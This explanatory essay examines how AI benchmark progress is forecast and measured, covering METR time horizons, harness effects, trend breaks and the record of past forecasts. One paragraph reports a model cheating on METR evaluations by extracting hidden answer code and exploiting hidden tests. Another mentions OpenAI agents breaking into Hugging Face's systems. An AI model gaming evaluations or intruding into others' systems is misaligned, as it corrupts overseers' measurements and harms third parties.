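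A forecaster who can't choose between the trends can give each one a probability. If each gets one third, the chance that the horizon exceeds 30 hours is two thirds, because two of the three trends pass that mark. The forecaster should then widen the range to allow for errors that affect all three trends, such as an error in the single model's estimate that they all start from. METR lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% in March 2026, and a 20% cut to the starting point would reduce 92 hours to 73.

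The selection of models is another source of error. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity and may skip some releases. If it skips a model that would have set a record, the trend line can look flatter than it should.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR can measure a model's time horizon well only if many of its tasks are too hard for the model. If the model completes nearly all of them, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any task in the set, and METR can only estimate it by extending the fitted curve.

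This happened within months of the January estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated". According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR then put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable.

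METR tested this model about four months after Opus 4.5 came out. For that date, the three doubling times in the table give horizons of about 8, 10 and 14 hours. The measured interval of 8.5 to 55 hours only just excludes the slowest trend and can't separate the other two, because the test had too few tasks hard enough for this model.

METR has since changed its methods. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) relied on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was a larger update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the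 old ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially.

New tasks make it possible to measure progress again, but they make old and new results harder to compare. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody can predict test scores for the models of 2035, because nobody has yet built tests hard enough for them. Forecasters can instead extend a trend in time horizons or in scores on a common scale, but someone still has to create harder tests to check the forecast.

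### The software around the model

A model's score on a test can change a lot depending on the software, often called a harness, that passes tasks to the model and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a model learns to handle unfamiliar, puzzle-like environments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with a harness called the Provider Adapter, but 62.7% with the test's neutral Standard harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

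The higher figure is closer to what Astra can do with software that suits it, and the lower one is better for comparing it with other developers' models. A forecast that some model would reach 90% by the end of 2026 would have come true with one harness but not the other. If someone plotted older models' Standard scores and then added Astra's 99.9%, part of the jump would also come from the software.

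Cheating causes a similar problem. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the measured time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. The same model gets a longer horizon if METR counts runs with cheating as successes than if it counts them as failures. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

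Closed-book tests give models fewer opportunities of this kind, because the model has no tools and only has to produce a short answer. The score still depends on how much thinking the model is allowed to do, so a forecast should specify that amount.

### Breaks in the trend

Even with perfect measurements, a forecast can be wrong because the pace of progress can change. Ho and colleagues looked for such a change by fitting two connected straight lines to the record-setting models. They used a program to find the best meeting point, which was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 afterward. Someone who had extended the earlier line for a year from that point would have predicted about half the gain.

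It is also easy to see a break where there is none. Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, where they knew the true pace. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when the pace didn't change at all, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. An apparent break is therefore a reason to look for a cause. In this case, reasoning models were a plausible cause, although the best-fitting date for the break came several months before the first of them.

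A break in the trend can also mislead methods that don't use dates. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether the way a model solves easy questions predicts how well it will do on hard ones. Language models judged which of two correct solutions suggested the more capable model, and the researchers calibrated these judgments on models from the previous six months. For models from late 2025 and early 2026, the judges' average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for guessing that every new model would match the average older one.

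When the researchers repeated the test on early 2025, the judges failed badly in mathematics. They had been calibrated on models that predated reasoning models, and reasoning models had changed the relationship between how a solution looks and the ability of the model that wrote it. The judges' error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models but 6.20 for the five reasoning models, whose ability they underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. If a unit works as it does on WinoGrande's scale, a model that gets 90% of a set of questions right would appear to get between 31% and 52%. Hiding the written reasoning from the judges roughly halved the error but didn't remove it.

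Another break in the trend may be under way. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from August to October 2026 so it could measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks the use of AI in research probably explains most of the acceleration.

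The public can't fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two further cautions from METR. The first is that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. The second is that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, so the choice of starting year could again make later growth look fast.

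The result also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. The change is smaller in OpenAI's figures. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, although the two versions may not be strictly comparable.

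Some forecasters expected growth to slow instead. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, estimated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of developers' computing power and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's November report found no evidence of a major bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident. A forecast for 2027 should therefore allow for both a faster and a slower trend.

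### Pauses and shelved releases

A trend over release dates also reflects decisions about what to train and release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, after further incidents, the Associated Press reported that the company had paused training its latest models until it had better safeguards.

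Safety concerns also led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so users waited at most seven weeks longer for a new Astra model. At 14 points a year on the Epoch index, seven weeks of progress is about two points. A delay that short matters little to a forecast for the end of 2027 unless the predicted score is very close to the threshold.

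A long pause would matter much more. Six months without a better model would leave the score about seven points below the trend, which is half a year's progress. Past scores are almost no help in estimating how likely such a pause is, because no leading developer has yet stopped for that long. The chance depends on accidents, laws and agreements between companies, such as the training limits Pachocki has proposed. A forecaster has to estimate it separately and combine it with the trend.

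Developers can also keep training models without releasing them. Public scores would then stay flat while the unreleased models improved, and could jump at the next release. A forecast should state whether it covers only publicly available models or any model whose score a developer publishes.

### From test tasks to real work

A trend on a test can continue without bringing the improvement people expect. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's plot often imply that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers, though the plot measures software tasks.

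In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared the trend with records of how AI agents perform at OpenAI and Google. He found that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's data for faulty tools and unclear instructions. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's tests were roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times longer. He also found that the task length at OpenAI had grown much more slowly since June than the METR trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied.

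The slow growth depends partly on his choice of 80%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a post from November, gives success rates for two groups of longer tasks. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates, made by placing each group at the middle of its range and fitting METR's curve to the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
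| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At a 50% success rate, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's recent trend. At an 80% success rate, it grew by only about a third. The 80% estimates are less reliable because they are for tasks much shorter than any in the data, but the October estimate is close to Naam's.

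Agents can handle much longer tasks than before but remain unreliable on short ones, probably because success at OpenAI depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents there succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. An agent that is bad at one kind of work may not do much better on a shorter task of the same kind.

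These records can also be misleading because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. The success rate understates progress if researchers assign harder tasks as the models improve, and overstates it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents fail. OpenAI acknowledges that such changes may have affected its figures.

METR's November update supports part of Naam's case, though it wasn't a reply to him. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam notes that METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold between its tests and real work, because an expert in a field can be much faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. The gaps he found are three to four times larger than that.

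But AI can still contribute a good deal to real work when its horizons there are short. METR learned at Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by completing projects alone. A researcher can save hours with an agent that fails often if its mistakes are easy to spot. The benefit to the whole company is smaller than the benefit to one task. OpenAI's first post on the subject, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of agent use.

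Naam's data therefore count against using METR's trend to predict when agents will work reliably without supervision, but they don't show that the trend has stopped. A forecast of closed-book scores has the same limitation, because a model that answers 90% of test questions correctly may do worse on users' questions, which are vaguer.

### Popper's objection

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the future course of history. His reasoning was that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can scientifically predict what people will discover in the future.

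His argument works well against predictions of what a discovery will contain. Someone who could have explained in 2021 exactly how to train a reasoning model would already have made the discovery rather than predicted it.

A rate can be predicted without predicting the individual events behind it. A fire insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones, and a forecaster can predict that the Epoch index will rise by about 14 points without being able to name any of the methods that will raise it. Popper himself accepted that economists and others could predict what would happen under stated conditions.

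The insurer's estimate is reliable because fires are numerous and mostly independent. If AI progress came from about a hundred small, independent improvements a year, chance would typically change the yearly total by only about 10%. But if it depended on one big discovery every four years on average, any given year would have only a 22% chance of containing one, and progress in few years would be close to the average. AI seems to progress in both ways, since developers constantly make small improvements but the pace also nearly doubled around the time reasoning models appeared. Popper's argument therefore doesn't rule out predicting a rate, but it explains why the forecaster can't know when the rate will change.

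Another objection is that there may be no meaningful rate to predict. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that test scores may show only which of two models is better, not by how much. A small gain in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. This is a serious problem for claims that AI in general is progressing twice as fast, because the units of the Epoch index come from its formula, and another formula could stretch or compress the scale. It is less of a problem for a forecast that a model will answer 90% of a fixed set of factual questions, because that is a count of correct answers.

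Popper's argument is also weaker for world knowledge than for most other abilities. Someone already knows which architect designed Kiruna's old town hall, so a model that learns the name hasn't discovered anything. The forecaster only has to estimate how many such facts developers will store in their next models. A new training method could still change that number, but nearly three years of new methods made little or no difference for obscure facts in models of a fixed size.

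## How earlier forecasts turned out

For several years, people have published forecasts of how AI systems would score on tests by specific dates, and many of those dates have passed. Comparing the forecasts with the results shows how large an error a careful forecaster should expect. Most of the forecasts were about mathematics and programming, but one of the earliest forecasting contests included a test of academic knowledge.

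### A contest on knowledge and mathematics

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any model would have reached on each of four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MMLU tested academic knowledge, and MATH required models to write out answers to competition math problems. The other two tested whether models could recognize what happens in videos and classify images altered to fool them.

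| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The forecasters had also given ranges that they thought were 90% likely to contain the result, but the MMLU and MATH results both fell outside them. On MATH, the best score in 2021 had been 6.9%, and Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected 52% by 2025. Models almost reached that score three years early.

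The MATH error was so large because Google happened to announce the 50.3% score, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic.

Two conditions may partly explain the forecasters' errors. The prize money averaged only about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast with no such limit, and the group gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

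For the second year, Steinhardt made his own forecasts and explained them in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). The table compares his medians with Hypermind's from July 2022.

| | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind's median for June 2023 | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| Steinhardt's median for June 2023 | 82% | 73% |
| Result | 86.4% | 69.6% |

This time Hypermind's forecasters did worse on knowledge than on math. They expected the best model to get 27.5% of the MMLU questions wrong, and GPT-4 got about half that many wrong. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the MMLU result was again far outside their range, while the MATH result was inside it.

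Steinhardt noticed at the time that Hypermind's MMLU forecast was too low. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva beat it by about 20 points on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test. Combining these two existing methods would give a score of about 67.5 + 20/3, or 74%, which was above Hypermind's median.

A straight-line projection would also have been more accurate than Hypermind's forecast on MMLU. Steinhardt estimated that scores had been rising by 1.2 points a month. At that rate, a score of 67.5% would reach about 82% a year later, 4 points below the actual result. The same method failed on MATH, where extending the recent pace gave 85%, 15 points too high. Progress on other tests had usually slowed after a large first jump, so Steinhardt assumed that progress on MATH would slow to 60% of its earlier pace, and came much closer.

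Steinhardt's reasoning held up fairly well too. He expected MMLU scores to rise mainly because developers would build larger general-purpose models, and GPT-4 set the record without any special training for the test. On MATH, he forgot that larger models usually train on more text as well. The researchers who set the MATH record also had a method for choosing among several attempts at a problem. It added about 10 points, but it used training data that the contest's rules excluded. If it had counted, his MATH forecast would have been too low instead of too high.

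Knowledge was easier to forecast than mathematics in the first year, but Hypermind's forecasters didn't find it easier in the second. Knowledge scores rose more steadily than mathematics scores, so a simple trend predicted them better, although the forecasters didn't follow that trend.

Some of the relevant information was also secret. In a comment on Steinhardt's review, one forecaster wrote that he chose not to forecast the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Outsiders who forecast a test score a year ahead may be guessing the score of a model that already exists.

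### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events of many kinds. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table shows the average probabilities each group had given to the AI results that occurred, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

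| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Neither group's forecasts were clearly more accurate for knowledge than for mathematics. The superforecasters gave the MMLU result an even lower probability than the MATH result. In the tournament's first round, their 95th percentile forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, partly because many of them hadn't taken Minerva's result into account. The best score passed 55% a year early.

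The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost much less by 2024 than it did, and they overestimated by a factor of at least 30 how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. Their errors therefore don't support a general rule that technology moves faster than people expect.

Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

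The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

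The error is probably smaller than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out in a comment, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while a score of 14% would mean solving about two. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five about 5% of the time. The best of ten such models would do so 39% of the time, if their results were independent. The question was about the record score, so forecasters should have allowed for the luckiest model as well as the most capable one. The result still suggests that their forecasts were too low, but not by five years of progress.

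The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon were also too low. In April and May 2026, the institute asked what the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

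The experts' median implied that the horizon would double about every 216 days. Even the longest of METR's three doubling times is shorter, at 196 days, although METR calculated it for the 50% horizon. The final result for 2026 isn't known yet, but the medians will probably be far too low. Naam's November estimates, based on the Epoch index and METR's tests, put the 80% horizon at six hours for Google's models and nine for OpenAI's.

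### When progress was slower than forecast

Forecasters who expect fast progress have a different record. At the start of 2025, 421 people gave the website AI Digest their predictions for the end of that year. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

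| Test or quantity | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

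Two forecasts were almost exactly right, and only the SWE-bench forecast was too high. The forecasters had good reasons to expect a high score, since developers competed hard on that test and scores often rise quickly once they pass the halfway mark. But 88% may have been close to the highest score any model could get. All the models Epoch AI had run solved only 87% of the problems between them.

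Some forecasters predicted Cybench scores from how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend in past scores. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. This second group may have judged the models' abilities correctly but misjudged what companies would announce.

People who expected very powerful AI by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the rest, but they weren't more accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. A forecaster's view of when very powerful AI would arrive was therefore a poor guide to how well they would predict the next year's scores.

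*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI could take over AI research and then improve very rapidly. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score reached 74.5%, as the project acknowledges in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and was still below 85% at the end of the year.

Across all their measurable predictions for 2025, the authors judged that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, two years of the story would take just over three. Progress varied widely between measures, and the SWE-bench score rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. The authors also did the grading themselves, and a critic who gave more weight to SWE-bench would have arrived at a lower figure. To their credit, they published a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong.

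By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI agents had improved at programming faster than its authors expected over the previous three to five months. Two of them shortened their estimates of how quickly METR's time horizon doubles, Daniel Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Eli Lifland to 4.5. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), their forecasts of when AI would automate programming had moved slightly earlier again. The 65% figure therefore described 2025, and a forecaster who had used it to slow down every later forecast would probably have done badly in 2026.

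Other forecasters also revised their forecasts in response to AI progress in 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher lowered the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. A few months of slow or fast progress are a reason to adjust a forecast, but the AI Futures updates show that the next few months can justify the opposite adjustment.

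### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Some of the most influential forecasts are about dates that are still far off. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, wrote a report known as *Biological Anchors*. She used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation. Her median was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to around 2040.

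Neither date has arrived, so nobody can say whether she was right. But her forecast changed by ten years in only two years, which shows how sensitive such forecasts are to their assumptions.

Cotra's short-term forecasts are easier to judge. She came third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey. But in March 2026 she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software forecasts she had made for 2026 just a month earlier already felt "much too conservative". The trend up to 2025 implied a 50% time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In spring 2026, METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more.

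Even an excellent short-term record may not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100.

Skeptics' forecasts can be just as hard to score without an agreed measure and date. In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Less than four months later, the record on MATH jumped from 7% to 50%, which his critics can count against him. His supporters can reply that he was mainly arguing that larger models would remain unreliable, and chatbots still present false statements as facts.

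### Chatbots as forecasters

Researchers also ask AI models to make forecasts, often with access to recent news. They usually compare the results by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters.

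Metaculus, a public forecasting site, ran a tournament with 173 automated forecasters and 297 questions about events from January to May 2026. Ten human professionals answered 99 of the same questions and still did better than the leading programs, according to *FutureEval spring results* (2026). The programs differed in their software as well as their models. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates that good software around a model, which searches for evidence and combines several forecasts, improved results about as much as nine months of progress in the model itself.

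These results are weak evidence of how well chatbots predict AI progress, because most of the questions were about other things, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver or whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing. Asking a chatbot to "predict" old test scores wouldn't solve the problem, since those scores may have been in its training data.

### How large the errors were

Eleven of the median forecasts above were for a percentage score about a year ahead: Hypermind's six, four from the 2025 survey and the expert panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro. The result was higher than the forecast in nine cases and lower in two. The median error was about 10 percentage points, and the largest was 38.

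Those eleven are far from a random sample, because people write about forecasts that failed dramatically. The same few models also often determined several results at once. For example, Minerva's surprising mathematics score would have made almost any MATH forecast from 2021 look bad. Nine out of eleven is therefore weaker evidence of a bias than it would be if the results were independent.

A larger and less selective sample doesn't show the same bias. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). Javier Prieto analyzed the forecasts together and found no evidence that they tended to overestimate or underestimate progress. Forecasters may have underestimated language models, or scores on well-known tests, without underestimating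 AI in general.

The evidence that forecasters' ranges were too narrow is stronger, but it comes mostly from one platform. Three of Hypermind's six results were outside the expected range. If each range had a 90% chance of containing the result, and the results were independent, the probability of three or more misses would be about 1.6%. The results weren't independent, and the software kept some ranges too narrow, so the true probability is higher.

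Both results fell within Steinhardt's ranges, partly because the ranges were so wide. For MATH in 2023, he put an 80% chance on a score between 55% and 90%. A narrower range would have overstated how much he knew. He ranked himself about level with Metaculus and ahead of the other groups, but noted that he was judging his own forecasts against theirs and had only two results to go on.

None of these contests covered closed-book recall with short answers, which SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience measure. MMLU is the closest, but it is multiple-choice and also tests some reasoning. The contests are still a rough guide to how far off a forecast might be. Extending the trend on AA-Omniscience gave an estimate of 85% to 89% for September 2027. An error of 10 points either way would widen that to between 75% and 99%, though a model probably can't reach the top of that range if the answer key contains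 even a few mistakes.
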